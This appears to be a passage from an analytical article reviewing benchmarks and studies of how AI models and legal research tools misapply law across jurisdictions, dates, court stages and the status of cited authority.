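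The near-perfect scores partly reflect how the researchers selected the questions. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on the answer and cited suitable sources. This removes badly written questions, but it also removes questions that one of the three models got wrong, including any where it applied Californian law to Germany. GPT-5.6's score of 99.6% is therefore weak evidence of how often it would apply another place's law on unfiltered questions, because its predecessor had already answered these questions correctly.

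The combination questions also look easier than they should be. Choosing the right combination ought to require knowing all three answers, yet several small models did better on these questions than on single-jurisdiction ones. Qwen3-8B, for instance, scored 89.2% on combinations and 80.5% on single-jurisdiction questions. Many of the wrong combinations probably contain at least one conclusion that a model can easily reject, which is enough to rule out the whole combination.

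### What went wrong in the matching questions

GPT-5.6's 43.7% looks like a model that knows three countries' laws and mixes them up. The details of the scores make that reading doubtful.

Yang and colleagues do not state how many matching questions the test set contains. But for the first fourteen of their seventeen models, every matching score is a whole number of questions out of 536, so those models probably all answered the same 536. If so, GPT-5.6 passed 234 questions and failed 302. It got 75 of the 906 individual assignments in the failed questions right, or about 8%. Claude failed 70 questions but got 117 of their 210 assignments right, or about 56%.

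If a model swaps two places' rules, the third assignment is still correct. GPT-5.6 must have missed all three places in at least 227 of its 302 failures. Even a model that shuffled the three correct conclusions at random would do better, since about 20% of the assignments in its failed questions would be right by luck. (That figure assumes a list of exactly three conclusions, and a longer list with decoys would lower it.)

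The citation scores are also hard to explain by swapped rules. *CrossLex* scores the sources a model cites separately from its answer. A model that attached California's conclusion to Germany would presumably still cite Californian and German sources, and so keep much of its citation score. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the paper's averages and do not appear in the paper itself. All figures are percentages.

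| Model | Single-jurisdiction questions passed | Matching questions passed | Correct assignments in failed matching questions | Citation score, passed matching questions | Citation score, failed matching questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 43.7 | 8 | 37 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 40.5 | 6 | 53 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 86.9 | 56 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 71.8 | 57 | 48 | 48 |
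| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 27.6 | 48 | 29 | 25 |

When GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed a matching question, they usually got nearly everything wrong, including the citations. The most likely explanation is that they often gave incomplete answers or used a format that the scoring software could not read. A large drop in legal ability is less plausible, because a question passed the filter only if the models' predecessors agreed on the right answer. Yang and colleagues do not discuss whether answers were incomplete or unreadable, but the models' raw answers would probably show this.

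Genuine mix-ups are more plausible for Claude, Qwen3.7-Max and Llama, because they usually got part of a failed question right and cited sources about as well as on the questions they passed. But Claude's drop from 98.3% on single-jurisdiction questions to 86.9% on matching questions exaggerates the difference, since each matching question gives it three chances to fail. It got 5.8% of individual assignments wrong, compared with 1.7% of single-jurisdiction questions. Some of that gap could be because the options in matching questions are worded more alike.

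Qwen3.7-Max answered every single-jurisdiction question on Chinese law correctly, but in the matching questions it assigned China the right conclusion only 79.5% of the time, compared with 94.4% for Germany. Lack of knowledge does not easily explain these errors. The model may have given China another country's conclusion or chosen a decoy that is correct nowhere. A tally of the wrong options each model chose would help distinguish the two, but the main results give only overall scores.

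### Researching several states at once

*CrossLex* supplies a list of conclusions, but a lawyer with a question about several states has to find the law first. *VLAIR*, an October 2025 study by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, tested this kind of research with 200 questions on US law. It compared ChatGPT and three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with lawyers who could use any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

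The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores averaged 14 points lower than on the rest. Vals AI reports that every participant except ChatGPT did significantly worse on these questions. That includes the lawyers, whom it counts as participants, although the written findings give no separate average for them.

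The hardest question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The lawyers scored 55% on it. In *Readme*, a commentary for the law firm Dentons Canada, Hurlburt (2025) notes that people and AI products both struggled with such fifty-state surveys, but that the lawyers did materially better.

Little of this was conflation. Counsel Stack timed out and gave no answer to the fifty-state question. Alexi did not look up every state's law and summarized an incomplete secondary source. ChatGPT's answer was substantively correct, but it cited an article instead of the statutes. Because there were only 14 questions, a zero on one of them would lower a 75% average by more than five points.

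The questions also included instructions such as "Search California primary law", which made the products less likely to apply another state's law. One instruction named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake, but the lawyers and three of the four AI products identified the error and answered under the correct law. Vals AI excluded the question from its results, but the answers are a small piece of evidence that research products can detect when a stated jurisdiction doesn't match the legal question.

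Newer systems still have more trouble when they must reconcile several authorities. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), updated in August, tests AI agents that search for cases and statutes before answering. An answer passes only if it contains every element required by the lawyers who wrote the question. Across all models, 20.7% of answers passed on questions that required reconciling several authorities, compared with 28.4% on the whole benchmark. Every model scored 6 to 17 points lower on these reconciliation questions than on the others.

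That category includes conflicting decisions and overlapping federal and state schemes as well as comparisons between states. The strict grading may also widen the gap. A question about three states may have more required elements than a question about one, which would give an agent more ways to fail it even if it never attributes a rule to the wrong state. The leading model, Claude Opus 5, passed 55.3% of the questions outright but earned 90.6% of the available points under partial credit.

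### Foreign law in Australian answers

Better evidence of imported law comes from Australian lawyers who read the answers. In February 2024 the law firm Allens (2024) put 30 questions from ten areas of practice to five models, three times each. Senior lawyers marked each answer out of ten, with five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. They found that "infection" by the law of larger jurisdictions was a significant problem for smaller ones like Australia.

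Linklaters' *Australia*, a summary by the firm's international partner, reports that many answers cited authorities from the UK or the EU, or included legal analysis that was correct there but not in Australia. When asked whether intellectual property rights could prevent the re-use of a price index, Anthropic's Claude 2 cited a nonexistent Australian decision called *Navitaire Inc v Jetstar Airways*. There is a well-known English case called *Navitaire v easyJet*, and Claude 2 appears to have replaced the British budget airline with an Australian one and the English court with an Australian court.

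A citation check would show that the Jetstar case was fabricated. Its resemblance to the English decision suggests that the model drew on foreign material and presented it as local law. Linklaters adds that the English decision concerned copyright in software and was hardly relevant to the question.

The 2025 edition repeated the same 30 questions that April, with seven systems and a panel of 23 senior lawyers. Every prompt included an instruction to answer as an experienced Australian lawyer "applying Australian law", so the country was always specified (Allens, 2025). Allens (2025) reported that the average mark for substance rose from 1.92 to 4.3 out of five, but it still listed "cross-jurisdiction infection" among its main findings.

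Newer models account for much of the improvement, but perhaps not all of it. Allens had published sample answers and commentary in 2024, and the newer models may have been trained on this material or retrieved it through web search. The firm found no answers copied word for word, but could not rule out a subtler effect.

The clearest example of answers using another country's law came from one of the patent questions. It asked how an Australian court would decide whether an organism made with newer gene-editing technology falls within an existing patent. Nearly every response from every model mentioned the "doctrine of equivalents", which can extend a patent to a product that falls outside the literal wording of its claims but works in essentially the same way. Allens notes that the doctrine is part of patent law in places such as the US and the UK, but not in Australia.

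One GPT-4o response, generated with web search off, correctly stated that the doctrine is not part of Australian law. It then used the doctrine in its analysis anyway, claiming without a source that a Canadian case on the subject "has influenced Australian jurisprudence". Ignorance of Australian law cannot explain this error, since the response had already stated the law correctly. Other responses cited invented Australian cases to support the doctrine, which hid the fact that the rule came from another jurisdiction.

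Foreign sources also appeared in an answer to a question about a contract in Parramatta, New South Wales. Google's Gemini 2.0 relied mainly on a Canadian crowd-sourced legal guide, and the only primary source it cited was an English case from 1962. English decisions can be persuasive in Australia, so citing one was not necessarily an error, but Gemini relied on it without establishing that Australian courts apply the same rule.

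These examples show that models sometimes apply another jurisdiction's rules, but not how often. The marking scheme had no separate category for this error and counted it under substance with every other legal mistake. Allens reports that the models were particularly effective in well-understood areas of law that countries have harmonized. In those areas an imported rule may match the local one, so high marks do not show that the models relied on Australian law.

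All the models in the benchmark's 2025 edition are now well out of date. *Breakthroughs and pitfalls* (Stiel, Chen and Tridgell, 2025) describes the benchmark as annual, but a 2026 edition does not appear to be out.

### When the model does not know the local rule

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) compared models' legal knowledge across Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They took 100 problems about housing, work, family, crime and traffic from a legal advice forum on Reddit and removed clues to where each had happened. They then gave each problem to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times, once set in each city. The model had to answer the question, name the specific provision that supported its answer, and summarize that provision. Two qualified lawyers compared the summaries with the text of the provisions.

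| City | Responses with any error (%) | Responses with a major error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 45 | 24 |
| London | 55 | 37 |
| Sydney | 61 | 46 |

The total includes both minor and major errors. One response about Los Angeles correctly gave a landlord's deadline for returning a deposit as 21 days but cited the subsection next to the right one, which counted as minor. A response about a Sydney defendant who flees before his court date contained a major error. It cited a real New South Wales provision as allowing a court to issue an arrest warrant, but that provision covers offenders whose parole or similar orders have been revoked on the basis of false information.

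Only 0.5% of responses named a law that does not exist. The usual error was to cite the wrong section of a real law or misdescribe its content. Of the Sydney responses that cited the federal Fair Work Act, 39% contained an error, as did all 32 that cited the New South Wales Residential Tenancies Act. Both laws apply in Sydney, but the Fair Work Act covers the whole country, so more people have probably written about it online.

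Curran and colleagues suggest that models make more errors about laws that appear less often in their training data, though they could not inspect the data to check. How a place organizes its law might also affect the number of errors. The responses about Los Angeles cited 37 different laws, mostly large California codes, while those about London cited 78. A rule's location may be easier to learn when one code covers most of family law.

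These errors look more like gaps in knowledge than law taken from another place, but the study cannot fully separate the two. Its lawyers checked whether each summary matched the provision it cited, not whether it matched another place's law. Several Australian states have their own Residential Tenancies Act, so some of the wrong section numbers could come from a neighboring state's act of the same name.

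An earlier study, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), found similar differences within the US federal courts. It ran more than 800,000 queries about federal cases on four models, all now obsolete. On questions with a checkable answer, such as which court decided a case, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The models did best on Supreme Court cases, worse on those from the courts of appeals and worst on those from the district courts, where most federal litigation begins.

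Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on a group that included the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and the Second, which covers New York. But they did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential, so prominence does not fully explain the results. Dahl and colleagues worried that uneven performance would lead to a legal "monoculture", in which models repeat the law they handle best and obscure real differences between courts.

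One of their experiments suggests how ignorance of a local rule could lead a model to use another place's law. When they asked which justice had written a Supreme Court opinion, each model named some justices far too often. For Llama 2, one of these was Joseph Story, a famous justice of the early nineteenth century. A model that lacks the New South Wales notice period might similarly give a more familiar one from England or California. That answer would be conflation, even though ignorance caused it.

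Asking a model the same question repeatedly can help identify guesses. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and assessed the most common response. The more often a model repeated that response word for word, the less likely it was to be wrong. Repetition might not reveal an imported rule, since a model that has learned the English rule thoroughly could give it all ten times when asked about Sydney. Dahl and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their harder tasks, where they counted an error only if two answers to the same question contradicted each other.

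## When the answer uses the law of the wrong date

A Thai woman died leaving no spouse, children, parents or named beneficiary, and her sister claimed her old-age payment from the national Social Security Fund. In 2014 Thailand's Supreme Court rejected the claim because the statute then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. An amendment added them in 2015. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark built from Thai court decisions, uses the case to show how a model that applies the current statute can wrongly conclude that the sister inherits.

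That answer is an example of *newer-law bias*, the tendency to apply current law to events that an earlier law governs. *Staleness* is the opposite error, in which a model applies a superseded rule because it doesn't know of a later change. A model that had never learned of the 2015 amendment would give the 2014 answer to a woman whose sister died last month, and the woman might never make a claim she would win. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) draws almost the same distinction for German statutes, between "post-cutoff staleness" and "recency bias".

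Training a model on more recent text should correct outdated answers, since the model then learns of the amendment. But it does not by itself stop the model from applying the amendment to a death in 2010, and it may make that error more likely. A developer who tested the updated model only on questions about current law would see an improvement and miss this error.

Questions about earlier law come up often in court. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite a provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. The figure for the Supreme Court is 67.1%. Benchmarks rarely take this into account. The researchers audited 53 legal benchmarks and found that ten give a date for every question and nine identify the version of the statute behind the answer. They say that none grades a model on the version, but *TALD-Bench*, a Chinese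 benchmark on their own list, does.

### Old rules that persist

India replaced its 1860 Penal Code on July 1, 2024, and the new code renumbered the offenses. Murder moved from section 302 to section 103. A year later, police officers told the Indian magazine Outlook that they still thought of the old section numbers when they framed charges. A model trained mostly on text from before the change could easily cite the old numbers.

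The old section numbers are still correct for crimes committed before the change, however. *Litigation 2025* (Luthra, Khazanchi and Hashmi, 2025) describes a memorandum from the state of Telangana under which the new code applies only to offenses both committed and registered on or after July 1, 2024. A model could therefore wrongly cite section 302 for a murder in 2025 or section 103 for one in 2023. Nobody appears to have published a test of AI models on this change, though it would separate the two errors well.

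An earlier Indian reform, the 2018 amendment to the Specific Relief Act, changed when courts order someone to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Judges previously had discretion over such orders, but the amendment made them the general rule, with exceptions. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave three chatbots 60 contract-law scenarios, ten of them about the amended act (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026).

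ChatGPT answered 7 of those ten correctly, Perplexity 6 and Meta AI 5. On the other fifty, they got 46, 40 and 36 right. The amendment was about eight years old by then, so it was probably in the systems' training data. John and colleagues suggest that decades of older judgments outweigh the newer rule in what a model has learned. If so, the error is not strictly staleness, because the training data already included the change, and a later training cut-off would not fix it.

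I don't think the test supports that argument much. Each system got only one more question right on the ten scenarios about damages and contract terms, which are unrelated to the amendment, than on the others. Some of the errors also had nothing to do with old law. Perplexity, for instance, invented a seven-day notice period where the amended act requires thirty days.

One of Meta AI's errors does fit the pattern. It treated a 2022 Supreme Court ruling on the amendment's retroactive effect as settled, although the court had recalled that ruling in 2024. It rated its confidence in that answer at 10 out of 10. All 19 of Meta AI's wrong answers in the test had a confidence rating of 9 or 10, so a user would have had no reason to doubt any of them based on the ratings.

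### Overruled precedents

Rulings can also become outdated, but the text of an opinion doesn't change to show that a later court has rejected it. Lexis+ AI made this kind of error when it relied on *Casey* after *Dobbs* had overruled it.

In a 2026 preprint, Eric Swidey of the company Third Wave Systems estimated how often this happens. He asked four models the same legal questions, collected 805 citations and confirmed that 441 referred to real decisions. Of those, 30 (6.8%) referred to a decision that a later court had overruled, vacated or otherwise treated negatively. The rate ranged from 5.8% to 7.9% across the models. Grok-3 had the highest rate even though it invented no cases, so a low fabrication rate does not ensure that the cited cases are still good law.

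The 6.8% may overstate how many citations are harmful. "Negative treatment" is a broad category, and a decision that a later court rejected on one point can remain good authority on another. AI models also did the classifying, although the full procedure confirmed or flagged all 64 overruled Supreme Court cases in a validation set. Because the kinds of treatment differ so much in seriousness, *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) proposes that models classifying them be scored by how severe their mistakes are, and provides 239 expert-labeled citations to test them on.

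A model connected to a legal database could in principle read the later opinion and identify what it overruled. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested that step in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. They gave five models the full text of each overruling opinion, typically around 17,600 words, and asked which case or cases it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. An answer that named only one of two overruled cases counted as wrong.

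The models did not always do better when the question named the earlier case and asked whether the opinion had overruled it. GPT-5 correctly answered yes in 75% of cases, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 42%, mostly because it answered "unknown". When the researchers asked instead whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models correctly answered no every time, evidently applying the rule that a court cannot overrule a decision that does not exist yet.

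GPT-5 also did better on newer opinions, identifying the overruled cases 82% of the time for opinions since 1954 and 35% of the time for those before 1882, though only 17 pairs are that old. Prior and colleagues call this dataset *LLMs Overruled?* and describe it as a probe of recency bias. It mainly measures reading, since the model is given the later opinion. A weak score on nineteenth-century opinions doesn't show whether a model would apply modern law to nineteenth-century events, or rely on an overruled case when it isn't given the later opinion. All five models tested are also more than a year old.

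### New law applied to old events

The most detailed evidence of newer-law bias comes from China, which replaced most of its main civil statutes at once when the Civil Code took effect on January 1, 2021. The Code absorbed and revised the Contract Law, the Property Law, the Marriage Law and several others, and courts then spent years deciding disputes that had begun before it. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces *TALD-Bench* (short for "temporal applicable-law determination"), built from 51,956 civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. The courts applied the older statutes in half of them and the Code in the other half.

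In one of their examples, a court decides a dispute in 2023 over a 2016 guarantee, a promise to pay someone else's debt. The Code is in force by then, but the guarantee predates it, so the older law ordinarily governs.

China's Supreme People's Court has set out exceptions in its *temporal-effect rules*, which determine which version of a law governs events at a given date. For instance, the Code can apply to earlier events if it better protects the parties' lawful rights or if the old law had no rule on the point. If the parties made a contract before 2021 and kept performing it afterwards, the Code governs a dispute about the later performance. A model therefore has to work out which event matters before it can choose a version.

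Each prompt gives the facts of the case and the plaintiff's claims, leaves out the court's reasoning, and asks which legal provisions should apply. The researchers take the provisions that the court cited as the correct answer. For each possible provision *i*, let yᵢ be the version the court applied and ŷᵢ the version the model chose, with −1 meaning that the provision does not apply. The score for a case is then

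|{i : ŷᵢ = yᵢ ≠ −1}| ÷ |{i : yᵢ ≠ −1 or ŷᵢ ≠ −1}|

The score is the number of provisions for which the model and the court cited the same version, divided by the number of provisions that either cited. Suppose the court applied two provisions of the old Contract Law. The model cites one of them correctly, cites the Civil Code's version of the other, and adds an irrelevant provision on property. It scores one out of three, or 0.33.

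Huang and colleagues ran nine models on four random samples of 100 cases from each half of the benchmark, using a high reasoning setting where the model offered one. The table gives the average scores. Its last column comes from a follow-up experiment that added a short reminder about dates to the instructions.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
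| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Every model scored above 0.70 when the Code governed and below 0.25 when older law did. Applying the Code in place of an older statute made up 69% to 94% of each model's errors, after weighting for cases that required several laws. The reverse error made up at most 14%.

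Some of those errors may have been cautious answers. The researchers score a response that cites both the old statute and the Code as wrong, and in an old-law case they class it as an error toward newer law. A lawyer would probably find such an answer more useful than one that cited only the Code.

Huang and colleagues later tested newer models, and all of them still did worse on old-law cases, although the best had narrowed the gap. With reasoning turned off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.12 on old-law cases and 0.79 on new-law cases. At medium effort, it scored 0.41 and 0.68. The extra reasoning seems to have improved its judgment about which law governs, because it gained 0.29 on old-law cases and lost only 0.11 on new-law cases. If it had just cited old statutes more often regardless of date, the loss would have been about as large as the gain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored around 0.3 on old-law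 cases at every effort setting.

### What the models know about versions and dates

To find out whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge, Huang and colleagues gave them two quizzes. In each of the first quiz's 50 questions, the models read a provision and had to say whether it came from the Civil Code or an earlier statute. For example, the Code lets the children of a dead sibling inherit in the sibling's place, while the old Succession Law gave this right only to descendants of a dead child. The models got 88% to 100% right. The second quiz had 16 questions on the temporal-effect rules, and every model scored above 80%.

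Both quizzes are easier than the cases. They offer two options, so guessing would get about half right, and the questions on temporal effect state the relevant timing outright. The researchers also chose provisions that had changed substantially, which makes the versions easier to tell apart. Even so, ignorance can't be the main reason Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.01 on old-law cases.

Models also seem to have little trouble following the order of events. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nine tasks involving time in Chinese law. Three tasks concern the history of statutes, four concern the chronology of a case, and two require the model to decide whether a legal deadline has passed. The table shows the scores of the two best models with reasoning turned on. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on the two tasks marked F1, which use a related measure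 that also runs to 100.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the date a version took effect | 80.6 | 85.8 |
| Name the version in force on a date | 58.6 | 60.6 |
| Say whether a version was in force on a date | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| Identify how two events relate in time (F1) | 92.8 | 88.2 |
| Count the days between two events | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| Put four events in order | 98.2 | 98.2 |
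| Find the events before, after or between others | 86.2 | 88.7 |
| Decide whether a right has lapsed | 69.4 | 74.4 |
| Decide whether a lawsuit came too late (F1) | 70.0 | 73.8 |

Both studies tested GPT-5.4. It put the events of a Chinese civil case in the correct order 98% of the time but scored only 0.24 on old-law cases in *TALD-Bench*. It did less well when it had to combine the dates in a case with a statutory deadline, as in the last two rows, although those rows cover only 180 and 109 cases.

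The low scores for naming the version in force partly reflect how the task works. In 85% of the errors, averaged across models and settings, the model named the right statute but got the version label wrong or left it off. The instructions treat a title without a label as the original version, so leaving off the label made an answer wrong even if the model had identified the correct later revision. Turning on reasoning made GPT-5.4 omit fewer labels but invent more. When the question supplied the version and asked only whether it was in force, both models in the table were right more than 90% of the time with reasoning and about 65% without it.

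*LexKairos* does not measure newer-law bias, because its questions about versions state the date to use. In *TALD-Bench*, the model has to infer that the date matters. Longer reasoning did not reliably help the nine models do this. On old-law cases, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.01 and 0.03 at every effort level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 0.13 and 0.15, but GPT-5.4 improved from 0.02 without reasoning to 0.24 at high effort.

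The version of Qwen3-30B that does not reason before answering had the highest old-law score among these models, 0.29, while the reasoning version scored 0.02. Skipping the reasoning seems unlikely to improve legal judgment, so the non-reasoning version may simply cite older statutes more often. Huang and colleagues do not report its score on new-law cases, which would show whether it does.

The cause of the bias is unclear. If older material outweighs newer, as John and colleagues suggest, the bias in China should run the other way, because courts there cited the Contract Law for two decades before the Code replaced it. Perhaps models learn to disregard the earlier statutes because commentary on the Code so often mentions that it replaced them. Huang and colleagues suggest that a later stage of training, in which developers reward good answers, may contribute to the bias, but they did not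 test this.

### A reminder about dates

The reminder in the follow-up experiment told the model to "pay attention to the timing of events in the case", to the temporal effect of the law and to retroactivity, but gave no rule for choosing between versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases rose from about 0.14 to between 0.47 and 0.50, depending on the effort setting. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only to between 0.10 and 0.13. Most models gained little when they did not reason before answering. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, went from 0.01 to 0.03 in its chat mode and from 0.09 to 0.39 in its reasoning mode.

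A longer reminder also explained non-retroactivity and its main exceptions. It helped some models further, raising Qwen3-80B from 0.39 to 0.51, but made almost no difference to others. The explanation would probably have helped more if the models hadn't known the rules.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can often reason about which law governs but don't do so by default. They also found that scores on general reasoning tests correlated only weakly with old-law scores when the models got no reminder (0.15 to 0.19), and more strongly when they got one (0.46 to 0.76). These correlations are based on at most 13 model settings.

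My main doubt is that the study tested the reminders only on old-law cases. A model that responded by citing older statutes in every case would show the same improvement, but its score on new-law cases would fall sharply. The longer reminder even asks the model specifically to consider whether the facts require the old law. The results show that a sentence about dates can change which law a model cites, but not whether it helps the model tell the two kinds of case apart. Testing that would require running the same prompts on new-law cases.

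The researchers also looked for a change in how the models reasoned. Before producing each word or part of a word (a *token*), a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Entropy* measures how widely it spreads those probabilities:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is about 0.69. If one has 95% and the other 5%, it is about 0.20.

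Huang and colleagues ran four models on their own machines and measured entropy where the name of a law or a phrase such as "entry into force" appeared in the written reasoning. Both reminders raised the average entropy in all four models. In Qwen3-30B, the longer reminder raised it from 0.32 to 0.46, and the old-law score rose from 0.02 to 0.45. The researchers think the reminder led the models to reconsider a choice of version they would otherwise have treated as settled.

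That is plausible, but the measurement can't establish it. The researchers acknowledge that entropy does not count the legal alternatives a model considers, and that they did not test whether the higher entropy caused the better scores. Qwen3-235B had higher entropy with the longer reminder than with the short one, but the same score. The reminder also changes what the model writes. After each mention of a law, a passage that compares two statutes can continue in more ways than one that cites only the Code, so entropy could rise without any change in how strongly the model favors one legal answer.

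### How much the wrong version matters

*TALD-Bench* covers a single reform in one country, and that reform was a wholesale replacement. Most legislatures amend statutes piece by piece and keep their names, so the results may not carry over. Prior and colleagues call their evidence of recency bias in German law mixed.

The benchmark also assumes that every court cited the right version. Two legally trained researchers checked the extracted facts and citations, but for only about 1% of the judgments. The scores depend on which provision a model cites as well as which version, so a model loses points for citing an irrelevant law even if it has the date right. This may matter less than it seems, because the scoring probably doesn't require models to match individual articles. The paper's appendix describes version labels that pair whole statutes with parts of the Code, and scores around 0.80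 on new-law cases would be very surprising under that stricter requirement.

An answer that scores low for citing the wrong version of the law can still give the litigant the right result, because the Civil Code keeps much of the earlier law's content.

In the Thai benchmark, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models the sections the court had relied on, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now. They graded the answers out of ten with the rubric Thailand's bar examiners use. On 428 questions where an amendment had changed the rule, the current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points. It made no difference on 331 questions where only the wording had changed. Where the legislature had repealed a section, leaving the model no current text to read, the score fell by 0.79.

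Those losses are modest on average, but the amendment decided the case of the sister who claimed the old-age payment. Checking the section numbers in an answer would not reveal the error, because her claim falls under the same section in both versions of the Social Security Act.

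## Procedure, substance and the authority of a source

An answer can use the right state's law, in the version in force on the right date, and still be wrong for the court or the stage of the case. Lawyers know the court and the stage from the case file, so they may not think to mention them in a question.

A model may apply one court system's procedure in another, as when it tells a claimant in Delaware's federal court to file an affidavit that only the state courts still require. Models also have to distinguish which court may hear a case from whose law governs it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that the EU covers these in separate regulations, Brussels I Recast for the court and Rome I for the governing law. A model could identify the right court and then wrongly assume that the law of that court's country applies.

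A model may also apply the standard for one stage of a case to another. Suppose a worker sues her employer in US federal court for discrimination. If the employer asks the judge to dismiss her complaint, the judge assumes the facts she alleges are true. If it later asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, she needs evidence from which a reasonable jury could decide in her favor. At trial, she has to persuade the jury that her account is more likely than not true. On appeal, the judges mostly accept the jury's view of the facts and reconsider only questions of law from scratch. An answer that she can't file without proof applies the summary-judgment standard to her complaint.

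Models can also misstate the legal status of what they read. A judicial opinion usually describes the parties' arguments and the lower court's ruling before giving the court's own decision on the legal question, called the *holding*. A judge who disagrees may add a dissent. Only the holding binds other courts, so a model that reports the dissent as the holding gets the law wrong even if it quotes the dissent accurately.

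Some errors about status are misreadings rather than conflation. Treating a Maine trial court's ruling as binding in Pennsylvania is conflation, because it extends a real ruling beyond its scope. But if an answer reports an argument the court rejected as the holding, and that argument isn't the law anywhere, the error is just a misreading.

### The Stanford study of research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that commercial legal research tools sometimes confused the stages of a case or misstated the legal status of what they cited. The paper is the full account of the study that Stanford HAI summarized in *AI on Trial*. The researchers compiled 202 questions about US law and registered them before testing, so they could not choose questions they knew the tools would get wrong. They tested three products that retrieve documents from legal databases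 (Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), along with GPT-4, which had no database.

Seventy of the questions were specific to a jurisdiction or time, covering disagreements between federal circuits, overturned cases and new developments. One was whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate an employee's disability that makes commuting hard. Of the rest, 80 covered general legal research, 30 covered simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

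The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, so the term covers much more than invented cases. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, Westlaw 42% and Ask Practical Law AI about 20%. Ask Practical Law AI scored so low mainly because 62% of its answers were incomplete. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about one question in six, Westlaw on one in three, and GPT-4 more often than any of them.

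Hallucination rates were only slightly higher on questions specific to a jurisdiction or time. That is weak evidence of how common conflation was, because the category combines place with date and the rate includes every kind of error. The study had no separate category for questions about procedure.

The tests ran between March and May 2024, so the rates describe the products as they were more than two years ago. The study does not cover the second version of LexisNexis's tool, which came out after the tests.

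### Inapplicable authority and misread opinions

The products listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answers and identify likely causes of error. The table shows the percentage of each product's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. The columns add up to more than 100 because an error could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
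| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor retrieval | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| Inapplicable authority | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Reasoning error | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

"Inapplicable authority" means a source from the wrong jurisdiction or court, a source about the wrong statute, or an overruled case. Combined with the overall hallucination rates, these percentages suggest that inapplicable authority contributed to hallucinations in about 6% of all Lexis+ AI answers and 8% of Westlaw's. These are not conflation rates, because citing the wrong statute isn't always conflation and some conflation probably falls under reasoning errors.

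Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with an inapplicable case about deadlines in the US Tax Court. When asked whether a judge should dismiss a suit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The answer depended on negligence law, but the search seems to have matched the question's procedural wording.

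Lexis+ AI also confused the trial and appeal stages of a case. Its answer was that appeals courts may change an award of attorney's fees whenever they give reasons, even if the trial judge did not abuse his discretion. The Nevada trial court opinion it cited does not support this; the court was reciting the standard that trial judges use to award fees. A lawyer who believed the answer would greatly overestimate a client's chances on appeal.

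Several answers stated the opposite of a court's holding or attributed someone else's position to the court. Westlaw's tool reported that the Tenth Circuit had found a federal sentencing statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land and cited the decision in which Missouri's Supreme Court had struck it down.

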